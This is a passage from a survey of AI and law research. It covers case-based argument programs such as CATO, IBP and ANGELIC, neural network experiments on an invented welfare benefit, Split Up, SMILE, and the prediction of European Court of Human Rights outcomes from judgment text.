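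The hierarchy helps both sides argue about how much the missing agreement matters. The distributor can emphasise its absence, because F4 is the only factor that supports the existence of a confidentiality agreement and the recipe case has no substitute for F4. The sauce maker can play it down by using another part of the hierarchy, where F4 and F21 both show that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. On this view, the signature was just one way of making sure the defendant knew.

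F16 is harder for the sauce maker to play down. It supports the claim that the information was available elsewhere, and no factor in Alder supports that claim. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down. By this definition F16 is significant and F4 is not. Their full rules also distinguish strong links from weak ones, and a strong link on the opposing side can cancel a weak one. (Zhang and colleagues used these rules to test language models, which found distinctions perfectly but were much worse at identifying the significant ones.)

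CATO could generate such arguments as examples when a student asked. In an evaluation of the program, graders marked its answers without knowing where they came from. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, CATO was among the best in the class on a test of argument skills but below average at writing legal memos. A memo requires more than the narrow skill that the hierarchy represents, including organising several arguments into a readable whole.

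### From arguments to forecasts

CATO sets out arguments for both sides but does not say who should win. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley turned it into a forecasting program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), which they published in 2003. They connected the five issues by a logical model, which *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) also uses. In outline:

```
plaintiff_wins   IF  trade_secret  AND  misappropriated
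trade_secret     IF  valuable  AND  kept_secret
misappropriated  IF  improper_means
misappropriated  IF  confidential_relationship  AND  information_used
```

IBP takes each issue that the factors raise and decides which side it favours. If all the relevant factors point the same way, that side wins the issue. If they conflict, IBP looks for precedents with the same combination of factors and checks who won them. It then puts the results into the logical model.

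IBP also accounts for how strong a factor is. Knockout factors nearly always decide a case. For example, plaintiffs did not win cases in which competitors already knew the information (F20). Weak factors hardly change a side's chances, and IBP does not treat an issue as disputed if only weak factors bear on it. In the sauce maker's case, F16 is the only factor that bears on the value of the recipe. If F16 counts as weak, IBP ignores that issue and forecasts a win for the sauce maker. Otherwise, it forecasts a win for the distributor.

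Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 cases, made up of CATO's 148 and another 38 that they had analysed for the purpose. They compared it with versions of HYPO and CATO and with several machine learning methods, which learned from the same lists of factors:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No forecast | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5% |
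| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% |

A program that learned rules from the cases reached 88 per cent, and CATO reached about 78 per cent. IBP's logical model without the precedents reached only 72.6 per cent, so the precedents seem to have contributed a good deal. The comparisons with CATO and with the model alone are less certain, because *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016) notes that the evaluation used a different number of cases for these two without explaining why.

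HYPO's low score comes mostly from abstentions. When it made a prediction, it was right 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than IBP. It was not designed to forecast outcomes and had no way to break a tie.

IBP got nine more cases right than Naive Bayes, a modest gain, but it could also show which issue had decided each forecast. All the methods in the table started from factors that people had assigned after reading the courts' decisions. These people knew who had won, and the judge had already sorted out the facts. A lawyer with a new client has neither advantage, so 91.4 per cent probably overstates how accurately IBP would forecast new disputes. A companion program, SMILE, was designed to find the factors in the text automatically, but its results were weaker.

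### Purposes, values and the age of a precedent

In 1998 Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed how to write a precedent as rules. The factors on each side form a reason to decide for that side, and the outcome shows which reason was stronger. The three invented precedents give these preferences:

```
Alder:   {F4, F6, F21}  >  { }
Birch:   {F14}          >  {F16}
Cedar:   {F16, F20}     >  {F6}
```

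If an extra factor always helps the side it favours, each precedent also settles any new case that is at least as strong for the side that won it. But the recipe case requires comparing {F6, F21} with {F16}, and none of the three precedents provides that comparison. This problem is very common. With thirteen factors, each side has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets, so there are about 67 million possible comparisons between them. Bench-Capon doubts that courts have ever decided enough cases to settle them all.

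In 1993, Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, argued that factors matter because of the purposes the law serves, and that a program should record these purposes alongside the factors. They illustrated this with old hunting cases. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox for sport when Pierson took it, and Post lost. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble was hunting ducks for a living when a neighbour drove them away, and Keeble won. Neither Post nor Keeble had caught the animals. The different outcomes make more sense if one purpose of the law is to protect people's livelihoods. This purpose also helps explain why a fisherman lost *Young v. Hitchens* in 1844, since his rival was fishing for a living too.

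Bench-Capon and Sartor later developed this into a method for constructing theories of a body of cases. Each factor promotes a value, such as respect for confidentiality. Past outcomes reveal which values courts prefer, and these preferences can be used to decide cases with combinations of factors that no court has considered. The sauce maker might argue that the court in Birch preferred protecting confidences to allowing the freedom to copy. This would help the sauce maker against a distributor who knew that the recipe was confidential. The distributor might reply that Birch was about the misuse of restricted materials, and that nobody misused any here. The two sides are offering competing theories, much as McCarty described.

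A program called AGATHA searched for such theories automatically. The theories it found typically gave the right outcome in 27 to 30 of 32 trade-secret cases. AGATHA did not need IBP's logical model, but people still had to list the factors in each case and say which value each factor promoted.

Berman and Hafner also pointed out that precedents can weaken as legal doctrine changes, until a good lawyer would no longer expect a court to follow them. HYPO treated all its cases as equal, though they came from different states and ranged from 1845 to 1980. CATO's method also treats cases as equal, since it represents each one only as a set of factors and an outcome.

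Changes in doctrine can also make old descriptions misleading. American courts allow the police to search a car without a warrant in some circumstances. The judges who introduced this exception in 1925 did not discuss privacy, but by 1976 the Supreme Court was treating it as an important consideration. Describing the 1925 case in terms of privacy now adds a concept that was not in the decision, while leaving privacy out makes the case hard to compare with later ones. Adding dates to the database would not solve this problem.

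### ANGELIC

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim developed the ANGELIC method in her doctoral work at the University of Liverpool. It is a way of writing down what a settled body of case law has established, so that a program can decide cases directly. The 2016 *Methodology* paper demonstrates it on CATO's hierarchy, with IBP's logical model at the top.

ANGELIC treats the hierarchy as an abstract dialectical framework, a structure from the theory of argumentation. It consists of statements, links between them, and an acceptance condition for each statement. Formally, the acceptance condition of a statement *s* is a function

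*C*ₛ : 2^children(*s*) → {accept, reject}

For every possible combination of accepted children, the function determines whether to accept *s*. In practice the developers write it as a list of tests. The program goes through them in order, and the first one that applies decides the matter. The condition for notice of confidentiality is:

```
reject  if  F23  (waiver of confidentiality)
accept  if  F21  (defendant knew it was confidential)
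accept  if  F14  (restricted materials used)
reject  if  F5   (agreement not specific)
accept  if  F4   (agreed not to disclose)
accept  if  F13  (non-competition agreement)
reject  otherwise
```

The program relies on the order of its lines instead of weighing the factors. An unspecific agreement defeats F4 and F13, which are about agreements, but it comes after F21 and so cannot defeat it. A waiver defeats everything. In the recipe case, the program reaches F21 at the second line and accepts that the distributor had notice.

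Each condition refers only to the statement's own children. If the courts change their view of what counts as notice, a programmer needs to edit only this list. The Nationality Act team, by contrast, found that the definition of a parent affected rules throughout its program.

The trade-secret model needed eighteen conditions. Most followed from the pattern of links and were quick to translate into Prolog. Four involved so many competing factors that the researchers made a first attempt and waited to see how it performed.

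The researchers tested the program on 32 cases whose factors were publicly available. The first version decided 25 correctly, or 78 per cent. The plaintiff had won all seven of the cases it got wrong, and five of them involved F16. Whenever F16 was present, the program treated the information as available elsewhere and therefore not a trade secret. It would have decided the recipe case for the distributor on this ground. The researchers reread the decisions and found that courts were less strict. In one case a competitor had spent over two thousand hours trying to copy the product and still did not have a fully working version, so the court held that the secret was not readily ascertainable.

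The researchers then let a unique product or the use of restricted materials defeat F16, which raised the score to 29 out of 32. After rereading two other decisions, they concluded that the original descriptions were wrong or incomplete, and correcting these raised the score to 31, or nearly 97 per cent. The corrections are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing which cases the program had got wrong, and they tested the result on the same cases. The final figure therefore shows that the model can fit these decisions, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on others. The more useful finding is that the researchers could trace seven errors to a few identifiable lines and labels, which is hard to do with a statistical classifier.

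CATO's existing analysis saved the researchers a lot of work. For the law on searching cars, they had to start from the decisions themselves, and they used 31 factors and 16 higher-level conditions to represent 10 cases.

### A trial with a law firm

In 2017 the Liverpool researchers tried ANGELIC with Weightmans, a British law firm that advises employers and insurers on claims for hearing loss caused by noise at work. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues report in *Noise Induced Hearing Loss* that the firm supplied a 35-page guide for clients, an 18-question checklist for staff, some anonymised cases, and access to its experts and case handlers.

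The researchers identified the main issues in a first discussion with the experts. One was whether the claimant had sued within three years of the date when he or she became aware of the hearing loss, or should have. They took further concepts from the guide, arranged them in a hierarchy, and used the checklist to make sure the lowest level consisted of questions a case handler could answer. They wrote the acceptance conditions, had the experts review them, translated them into Prolog and ran the program on the example cases. The experts then suggested more corrections, and the process continued until they were satisfied.

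The finished model had three issues, twenty intermediate concepts, fourteen base-level factors and 39 links. The experts' later corrections added factors and changed some interpretations, but left the main issues and intermediate concepts as they were. This suggests that most of the structure came from the guide and checklist that Weightmans had already written for its own purposes. A firm without such documents would probably need much more of its experts' time for knowledge acquisition.

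Weightmans found the results encouraging, but the program was a prototype and the firm never used it in practice. The trial showed that the method could represent a practical area of law well enough to satisfy experts. It did not measure whether case handlers made better or faster decisions.

### What still had to be done by hand

Encoding became the easiest of the six tasks in the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Once the experts have agreed on a hierarchy and its conditions, turning them into a program is almost mechanical. Checking improved too, because ANGELIC reports its conclusion at every level, so an expert can see where it went wrong. *Angelic Environment*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues, describes tools the Liverpool group built to store a model in a database and help developers verify and refine it.

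It became easier to update a program to reflect a court's change in the relation between existing factors, but a new factor still meant going back over the old cases. The *Methodology* paper recommends building such programs only when the law is settled, because otherwise the investment is hard to justify. The advice is sensible, but it excludes the areas where lawyers disagree most.

People still had to find the relevant decisions and choose the factors. HYPO and CATO let users keep competing arguments about a case instead of choosing one reading in advance, but only within the vocabulary their builders had selected. According to AcaWiki, the paper on CATO's evaluation does not explain how the hierarchy was developed, so it offers little guidance for building one in another area of law.

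Factor labelling remained the largest manual task. Most of the descriptions used to test IBP never became public, so later researchers had only 32. Sharing them would have saved work but would not have settled whether the labels were right. In *Televation*, one of the cases that ANGELIC first got wrong, the parties disagreed about whether the possibility of reverse engineering meant there was no trade secret, and the court stressed how long reverse engineering would take. On this point, the description given to the program recorded only that F16 was present.

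## Learning legal knowledge from small sets of cases, 1974–2021

The developers of ANGELIC specified by hand how the factors in a case combine to produce a result. A program could instead try to learn this from past decisions, given only a description of each case and who won. Researchers tried this well before HYPO, usually with few cases.

In 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard forecast Canadian decisions on capital gains tax with the nearest-neighbour method. Somebody first describes every case by the same list of yes-or-no facts, written as ones and zeros. The distance between two cases *x* and *y* is the number of facts on which they differ:

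*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

The program then predicts that a new case will have the same outcome as the old cases closest to it. The sauce maker's recipe case has factors F6, F16 and F21. It differs from Alder, which the plaintiff won, on F4 and F16, and from Cedar, which the defendant won, on F20 and F21. Alder and Cedar are both at distance two and Birch is at distance three, so the method gives no answer unless some factors count for more than others.

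FINDER, an Australian program of the 1980s, used a similar idea for disputes over lost property that somebody had found. Its co-developer Tyree thought that a fairly small set of facts was enough to predict the outcome of these disputes, but doubted that this was true of every area of law. *SHYSTER and the authorization of copyright infringement* reports a more basic objection from Anne Gardner, whose contract program separated easy questions from hard ones. She did not count statistical forecasting programs as artificial intelligence, because legal rules played no role in their data. This is slightly too harsh, since people choose the facts these programs use partly because the law makes them relevant, though the programs have no access to those reasons.

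### Neural networks around 1990

Neural networks offered a way to learn how much each fact counts. In the small networks of this period, an input layer takes in the facts of a case, one or more hidden layers combine them, and an output node gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the claimant wins. Each connection between nodes has a weight, and training adjusts these weights to bring the outputs for past cases closer to the correct answers.

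In *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, Aikenhead (1996) hoped that such learning would ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. One of his examples is PROLEXS, a Dutch system that decided whether an old case applied to a new one by adding up the weights of the conditions present and comparing the total with a threshold. At first a legal expert had to supply these numbers, which the developers found was difficult to ask of an expert. In a later version, a network learned them.

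The experts still had to choose the conditions, and someone had to decide which of them were present. John Hobson and David Slee trained a network on the English Theft Act 1968, with inputs that included whether the defendant had acted dishonestly. Aikenhead points out that dishonesty is itself an open-textured question. A person therefore had to answer one of the hardest parts of the case before the network received its input.

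### An invented welfare benefit

High accuracy would be more reassuring if it showed that a network had learned the right conditions. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested this with a benefit he had made up, which helped pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. Because he had written the rules himself, he could compare them with what the network had learned. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

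```
eligible  IF   of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
          AND  paid contributions in at least 4 of the last 5 relevant years
          AND  married to the patient
          AND  not absent from the UK
          AND  capital of no more than £3,000
          AND  hospital within 50 miles (for an in-patient)
               or beyond 50 miles (for an out-patient)
```

The first and last conditions are the awkward ones, because a claimant's sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65, and a long journey helps an out-patient's claim but defeats an in-patient's.

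A computer program generated 2,400 training cases. Half satisfied all six conditions. The rest fell into six equal groups, each designed to fail a particular condition, with the other details filled in at random. The program also added 52 irrelevant attributes to each case, making 64 inputs in all, because someone building a system without understanding the area of law might include everything available. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers and tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. The networks classified 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of these cases correctly, respectively.

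He then varied age from 0 to 100 for claimants who met all the other conditions. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have classed even a child as entitled to a pensioner's benefit. The output of the network with three hidden layers depended somewhat on age, but the threshold was far too low and differed by fifteen years between men and women instead of five. The condition about distance had practically no effect on the output of any of the three networks.

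They could do this and still score 99 per cent because most ineligible claimants failed several conditions at once. Suppose a network has learned *k* of the six conditions and assumes that the others are satisfied. It wrongly accepts an ineligible claimant only if the generator aimed that case at a condition the network does not know, and the claimant also happens to meet all *k* conditions that it does know. If each condition has an even chance of being met at random, the share of ineligible claimants it correctly rejects is

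1 − (1 − *k*/6) / 2ᵏ

This comes to 58.3 per cent for one condition, 83.3 for two, 93.8 for three and 97.9 for four. The network accepts all the eligible claimants, who make up half the cases, so knowing four conditions is enough for an overall accuracy of almost 99 per cent.

To check this explanation, Bench-Capon tested the networks on cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. A network that had learned four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83 per cent, so these networks must also have learned those four imperfectly.

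He then retrained the networks on cases of this harder kind. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent, but the other two reached about 98 per cent on the single-failure test and still scored 99 per cent on the original one. These two also learned conditions closer to the real ones. They accepted women from age 45 and men from 50, which is fifteen years too early for both but keeps the correct gap, and they placed the change in the distance condition at roughly 40 miles instead of 50.

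Both sets of networks scored about the same on the original test, so accuracy on that test could not show which networks were better. Researchers could look for the conditions only if they already knew them. Bench-Capon suggests that real benefit claims might resemble the harder training set, since people with no chance of qualifying rarely apply, but he warns against relying on this.

He also tried to recover the rules by training a network in reverse, with the decision as input and the claimant's attributes as output. Marriage, absence, capital and the five contributions stood out. Sex came twelfth, behind two of the irrelevant attributes, and neither distance nor the type of patient made the top twelve. The method gave a fair list of things to ask an expert about, but it could not show how age combined with sex or distance with the type of patient. A builder hoping to avoid writing rules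 would still have had to work out these combinations, which were the most difficult part.

### The experiment repeated

The networks of 1993 were small, so the missed conditions might have resulted from old software or too little data. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software, fifty times for each set-up, and added training sets of 50,000 cases. They also measured accuracy on separate tests in which only age and sex, or only distance and type of patient, could affect the answer. The table gives their average results, in per cent, for networks with one hidden layer.

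| Training cases | Original test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400, original kind | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400, single-failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000, original kind | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000, single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The first row closely matches the 1993 results. On the age test, a program that rejected everybody would score 57.5 per cent, so the network that scored 52.1 had learned nothing useful about pensionable age. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. The networks learned far more about both conditions from 2,400 single-failure cases than from 50,000 ordinary ones. With 50,000 single-failure cases, the age thresholds moved to the correct values, 60 and 65.

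Steging and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the benefit, with only the two awkward conditions and no irrelevant attributes. The networks learned both conditions almost perfectly from either kind of training set, so small networks could represent them. In the full problem, the other four conditions already accounted for nearly every rejection in the original training set, so learning these two would barely have improved the networks' accuracy on it.

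They also tested networks on a real area of law, the Dutch rules on when someone must compensate another person for damage. They reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different cases, 112 of which carry a duty to pay. Networks trained on a set that covered every possible case were right all or nearly all the time. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, still scored 98 to 99 per cent on the general test.

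One of the Dutch requirements is imputability, meaning that the act must be the person's fault or something for which the law or common opinion holds that person answerable. On cases where only imputability was in question, the networks trained on 500 cases scored between 91 and 94 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for a program that always found the act imputable. Steging and colleagues report that networks with three hidden layers wrongly imputed the act in 87.5 per cent of the cases where it was not imputable. That is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures, which imply a share between a half and three-quarters, but the result is poor on either figure.

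The small number of informative examples probably explains most of this. Of the 912 possible cases with no duty to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Half of the 500 training cases had no duty to pay, so the network had, on average, only about four examples from which to learn that a lack of imputability can defeat a claim by itself.

Better training data repaired the welfare networks, but designing the data took knowledge of the conditions. Steging and colleagues compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately. An expert using their method does not need to write a complete set of rules. It may be enough to say that age should matter and to give the right answer for a few dozen claimants who differ only in age. This is less work than building a knowledge-based system, but it won't reveal a condition the expert has forgotten.

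### Was it really about law?

Dan Hunter argued in 1999 that most neural network research in law was flawed because it used unsuitable data. He thought Bench-Capon's method was the most appropriate of those he reviewed, but did not consider the result a legal neural network, since the cases came from rules that somebody had already written. Aikenhead had asked earlier why one would not simply put those rules into a rule-based program.

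Aikenhead's suggestion would be right for an agency that wanted to pay the benefit, but the experiment had a different purpose. With real cases, nobody would have had an agreed set of conditions to compare with the network's, and 99 per cent accuracy would have looked like success. Comparison with the invented rules showed which conditions the network had missed, which is useful evidence about how far to trust networks trained on real decisions.

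Hunter was right that the experiment leaves out much of what makes law difficult. The invented benefit has no precedents that change the law, no conflicting values and no development over time. Bench-Capon said that his problem was open-textured only to somebody who did not know the conditions. He reported broadly the same results when he blurred the thresholds, but applying a blurred threshold is still much simpler than deciding what counts as a reasonable excuse.

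### Split Up

Real cases for training were scarce in the 1990s, and Aikenhead warned that a neural network trained on too few would pick up spurious patterns. Some researchers made up extra cases, but he objected that the network then learned a mixture of law and expert opinion. Andrew Stranieri and John Zeleznikow, who developed Split Up in Melbourne, tried to learn more from a small number of real cases by having experts supply the structure of the argument.

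Split Up dealt with the division of property after a divorce in Australia. The Family Law Act requires judges to consider factors such as what each partner contributed to the marriage and will need in future, but it does not set how much weight each factor has. Two judges can therefore follow the statute correctly and award different shares.

The developers and family law experts identified 94 relevant factors and arranged them in a tree of 35 arguments. The percentage each partner receives is at the top of the tree, and it depends on their relative contributions, their relative needs and the wealth of the marriage. Each of these depends on further factors, so that needs, for example, depend partly on health and earning capacity. The arguments follow a pattern from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a claim rests on data and a separate statement explains why the data support the claim.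 Split Up used rules to get from the data to the claim where the law or the experts gave a definite answer, and neural networks for many of the steps left to the judge's discretion.

The networks learned from 103 decisions of the Family Court in Melbourne. That would have been far too few for one large network with 94 inputs. Even if every factor had only two possible values, there would be 2⁹⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁸. A network that infers needs from four or five inputs has far fewer combinations to learn, and every decision that addresses needs provides an example for it.

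To achieve this saving, experts had to decide what belonged in the tree and which factors affected which conclusions. People then had to read the judgments and record the facts and intermediate findings, because a network that assesses needs can only learn from cases in which somebody has recorded how the judge assessed those needs. The networks removed one task, asking experts to put numbers on their own discretion, which PROLEXS had already shown they found hard.

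Another of Aikenhead's criticisms applies less to Split Up than to most systems. He objected that a network trained on conflicting cases tends to produce something in between, whereas courts often have to reject one of two lines of authority outright, and an average of the two would not be the law. But if similar couples have received 55 and 65 per cent, 60 per cent is a sensible suggestion. The objection still applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an asset belongs to the marriage. Discretion also makes such a system hard to evaluate, because an award five percentage points away from the judge's may be just as lawful.

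The Toulmin structure let Split Up give reasons for its conclusions, such as that poor health increases a partner's needs because it limits the ability to work. Aikenhead mentions the project as an attempt to justify a network's output after the fact. The expert's statement explains why health should matter, but the network might have given health almost no weight, just as the 1993 networks gave none to age. The explanation would then be legally sound but unfaithful to how the network reached its output. Because each network in Split Up was small, one could check this by changing only the partner's health.

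### SMILE

Split Up and the welfare networks all started from facts that people had already put into the right form. In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley identified the cost of doing this by hand as a main reason case-based systems were slow to develop and spread. With their program SMILE, they tried to automate factor labelling by learning from CATO's trade-secret cases.

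SMILE worked with individual sentences, because a whole court decision contains too much irrelevant text for a learning program with so few examples. People marked the sentences that showed a given factor, and the program looked for what these sentences had in common. It then labelled each new description of a dispute with every factor it detected.

The words in a sentence often don't show who did what. "Acme told Brown the formula" and "Brown told Acme the formula" contain the same words, but only one of them may describe a plaintiff giving away its own secret. Acme also probably won't appear in the next case, so anything the program learns about that name is useless. Brüninghaus and Ashley found that replacing names with roles, such as plaintiff and defendant, and adding grammatical information about who did what both helped. These changes gave the program general knowledge about language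 and lawsuits that it could not have learned from CATO's small collection.

Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, connected SMILE to IBP, the program that forecasts the outcomes of trade-secret cases issue by issue. A user could now type in a short account of the facts and get a forecast with reasons, whereas earlier factor-based systems had all needed a person to read the case first.

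SMILE found factors much less reliably than people did. IBP had reached 91.4 per cent with hand-labelled factors, but it scored lower with SMILE's labels. Its legal model was the same both times, so the drop roughly measures how much the human readers had contributed. Most of the difficulty lay in identifying factors in the text, and a better legal model would have done little to fix that.

Small labelling errors add up quickly. If a program decided each of CATO's 26 factors correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would describe only 0.98²⁶, or 59 per cent, of cases without a mistake. Many mistakes would not affect the outcome, but some would. If the program overlooked the sentence about the chemist in the recipe case, the distributor would lose its best argument before IBP had started. (In the 2020s researchers returned to this task with language models.)

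### Learning preferences between values

Two other systems left the factors and the legal structure to people and learned only how to resolve conflicts between them. The first was AGATHA, which searched for theories of a body of cases. According to Santosh and colleagues, an earlier program, CATE, let people build such theories by hand and test them, and AGATHA automated the construction with A* search. This standard method repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished solution, judged by its cost so far and an estimate of what remains.

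AGATHA could learn from a few dozen cases because people had already linked each factor to a value, which left it little to learn. Ranking five values takes at most ten pairwise comparisons, far fewer than it would take to compare every possible set of factors. The ranking is also short enough for a lawyer to read and dispute. But if the builder linked a factor to the wrong value, AGATHA could only search for the ranking that best made up for the mistake.

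The second system, Matthias Grabmair's VJAP, used numbers instead of a strict ranking. People supplied the factors, a model of trade-secret law and patterns of argument that refer to values. From decided cases, the program learned weights for how strongly each factor supports or harms a value such as the protection of confidential information. It then built arguments for both sides, calculated their strength and predicted that the stronger side would win. With weights, reverse engineering can count without always being decisive, which the first version of the ANGELIC program got wrong. Relearning the weights after a new decision is also easier than rewriting rules by hand. However, if courts started to rely on a consideration missing from the list of factors, VJAP could only adjust its existing weights until somebody added the new factor by hand.

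## Predicting court outcomes from text, 2016–2026

VJAP could forecast a trade-secret case only after someone had read it and listed its factors. By the 2010s many courts were putting their judgments online, and researchers began to train programs on the text alone, without factors, issues or rules. Training on text avoids most of the work of knowledge acquisition, since every judgment already records who won. Villata, Araszkiewicz and colleagues report in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* that about 18 per cent of the papers at the field's main conference in 1997 worked with collections of legal text, compared with roughly two thirds in 2021.

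### Counting phrases in Strasbourg judgments

The best-known example concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained a program to work out from the text of a judgment whether the court had found a violation. They used 584 judgments, of which 250 were about torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3), 80 about fair trials (Article 6) and 254 about private and family life (Article 8). They removed the section announcing the court's decision.

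For each article, they took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words and measured how often each occurred in every judgment. They also grouped sequences that tended to occur in the same judgments into 30 topics. A linear support vector machine, a standard learning program, then gave each of these features a weight, choosing the weights that best separated past violations from non-violations. To classify another judgment, it computes

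score = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the frequency of feature *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "violation". Nothing in this sum represents what the Convention requires, and the program knows who did what to whom only as far as a four-word phrase can show it.

Aletras and colleagues trained the program on nine tenths of the judgments, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on all of them. The best results came from combining the topics with the court's account of the circumstances. The program was right in 75 per cent of the Article 3 cases, 84 per cent of the Article 6 cases and 78 per cent of the Article 8 cases, an average of 79 per cent.

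Prakken blames this result for much of the excitement in the press about computers replacing judges. He points out that flipping a coin gives the right answer to half of all yes-or-no questions. That was the baseline here, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The average also weights the 80 fair-trial cases as heavily as the 254 about private life. With every judgment weighted equally, the program's accuracy was 77.5 per cent, or about 453 of the 584 judgments, while flipping a coin would be expected to get 292 right.

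The phrases clearly carry some information about outcomes. But most people who apply to the court never receive a judgment. In 2015 the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. The court does not publish the rejected cases, so the program could not learn from them, and its 79 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would advise someone considering an application.

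Aletras and colleagues also tested each section of the judgments separately. Using only the circumstances of the case gave 76 per cent accuracy, and using only the legal arguments gave 62 per cent. They took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. The evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because 360 of the 584 judgments had no section of legal arguments. They say these cases were inadmissible, which counts as a non-violation, but only 292 cases were non-violations, so inadmissibility cannot explain all the missing sections.

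### Facts written after the decision

If a judge decides that the parent in the benefits example had a reasonable excuse, the judgment will probably describe the child's fever, the nights without sleep and the missed deadline. A judge who rejects the excuse might write only that the applicant's son had been unwell. Both accounts are true. A program could learn to predict the outcome from the amount of detail about the illness, but it would be useless before the judge had written the judgment.

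Aletras and colleagues knew that the court writes its own account of the facts and might fit it to the result. They gave reasons for thinking the effect was limited: the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have established, it has to appear impartial, and the parties rarely dispute its summary. They could not check this because they had no access to the original applications.

Researchers at the University of Groningen found that some of the text Aletras and colleagues used contained the court's own arguments, which sometimes mentioned the outcome. When they left these arguments out, their program still averaged 75 per cent accuracy over nine articles, so the leaked outcomes probably made little difference.

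Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues then tested the subtler one in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), using documents called communicated cases. These contain a summary of the applicant's story and some questions, and the court sends them to the accused government, often years before the judgment. The researchers paired each document with the facts section of the final judgment in the same case. They trained programs on each kind of text and tested them on cases decided in a later year. One program was a support vector machine. The others, H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, were based on BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. The table gives the percentage of cases each program got right, with the score for always answering "violation" in the last column.

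| Decided in | Text | Support vector machine | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT | Always "violation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | final judgment | 78 | 84 | 87 | 60 |
| 2018 | communicated case | 68 | 68 | 66 | 60 |
| 2019 | final judgment | 79 | 92 | 90 | 58 |
| 2019 | communicated case | 67 | 65 | 61 | 58 |
| 2020 | final judgment | 62 | 56 | 57 | 67 |
| 2020 | communicated case | 65 | 62 | 60 | 67 |

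In 2018 and 2019 the programs did much worse with the earlier documents. The best forecasts were only eight or nine points better than always answering "violation". This comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers trained the programs on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so they could not learn that violations were more common. The two language models were more powerful than the support vector machine and better at finding patterns in the final judgments, where they beat it by 6 to 13 points, but they were no better at forecasting from the communicated cases.

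The results for 2020 are odd. Every program did worse than always answering "violation", and the programs no longer did better with final judgments than with communicated cases. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the texts, their vocabulary and the mix of countries, and found no explanation. Results for cases from 2016 and 2017 showed the same pattern as those for 2018 and 2019.

Hindsight may not explain the whole gap. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply and the court's investigation. Length was not the reason, since shortening the judgments to the length of the earlier documents barely changed the support vector machine's scores. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of biased wording from that of better evidence. This hardly matters for forecasting, because neither the judgment's wording nor the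 better evidence is available in advance.

Forecasting from the original applications would probably be harder still, because the court drafts the communicated cases and its questions can indicate what it considers important. In one Hungarian case, it asked whether the applicants' cramped prison conditions were inhuman or degrading. The court communicates only 15 to 20 per cent of applications.

Medvedeva and colleagues also describe an American study of complaints about lawyers' misconduct, in which programs predicted whether the bar association would investigate. Using the text of the complaint, the best program had an F-score of 0.52. (An F-score combines the share of a program's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Adding codes that the association's staff had assigned to the allegations raised the score to 0.70. These codes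 were in effect hand-made factor labels, and they helped more than anything the programs found in the text.

Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) published the forecasts of their system, *JURI SAYS*, on a public website. The system retrained every month and used communicated cases to predict the newest decisions. They reported accuracy of 75 per cent in 2020 and around 70 per cent a year later. These figures are lower than those from finished judgments, but predicting from communicated cases is closer to what a lawyer would need.

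### Did the programs use legal reasons?

Researchers can look up which features have the largest weights in a linear model. Some of the topics that Aletras and colleagues found make legal sense. A state's failure to enforce its own courts' judgments pointed towards a violation of the right to a fair trial. Long prison sentences pointed away from a finding of inhuman treatment, which fits the court's case law. Another topic, about people who had died, also correctly pointed away from such a finding, but for a reason unrelated to how anyone had been treated. In these cases the court concentrates on the right to life and rarely goes on to consider inhuman treatment separately.

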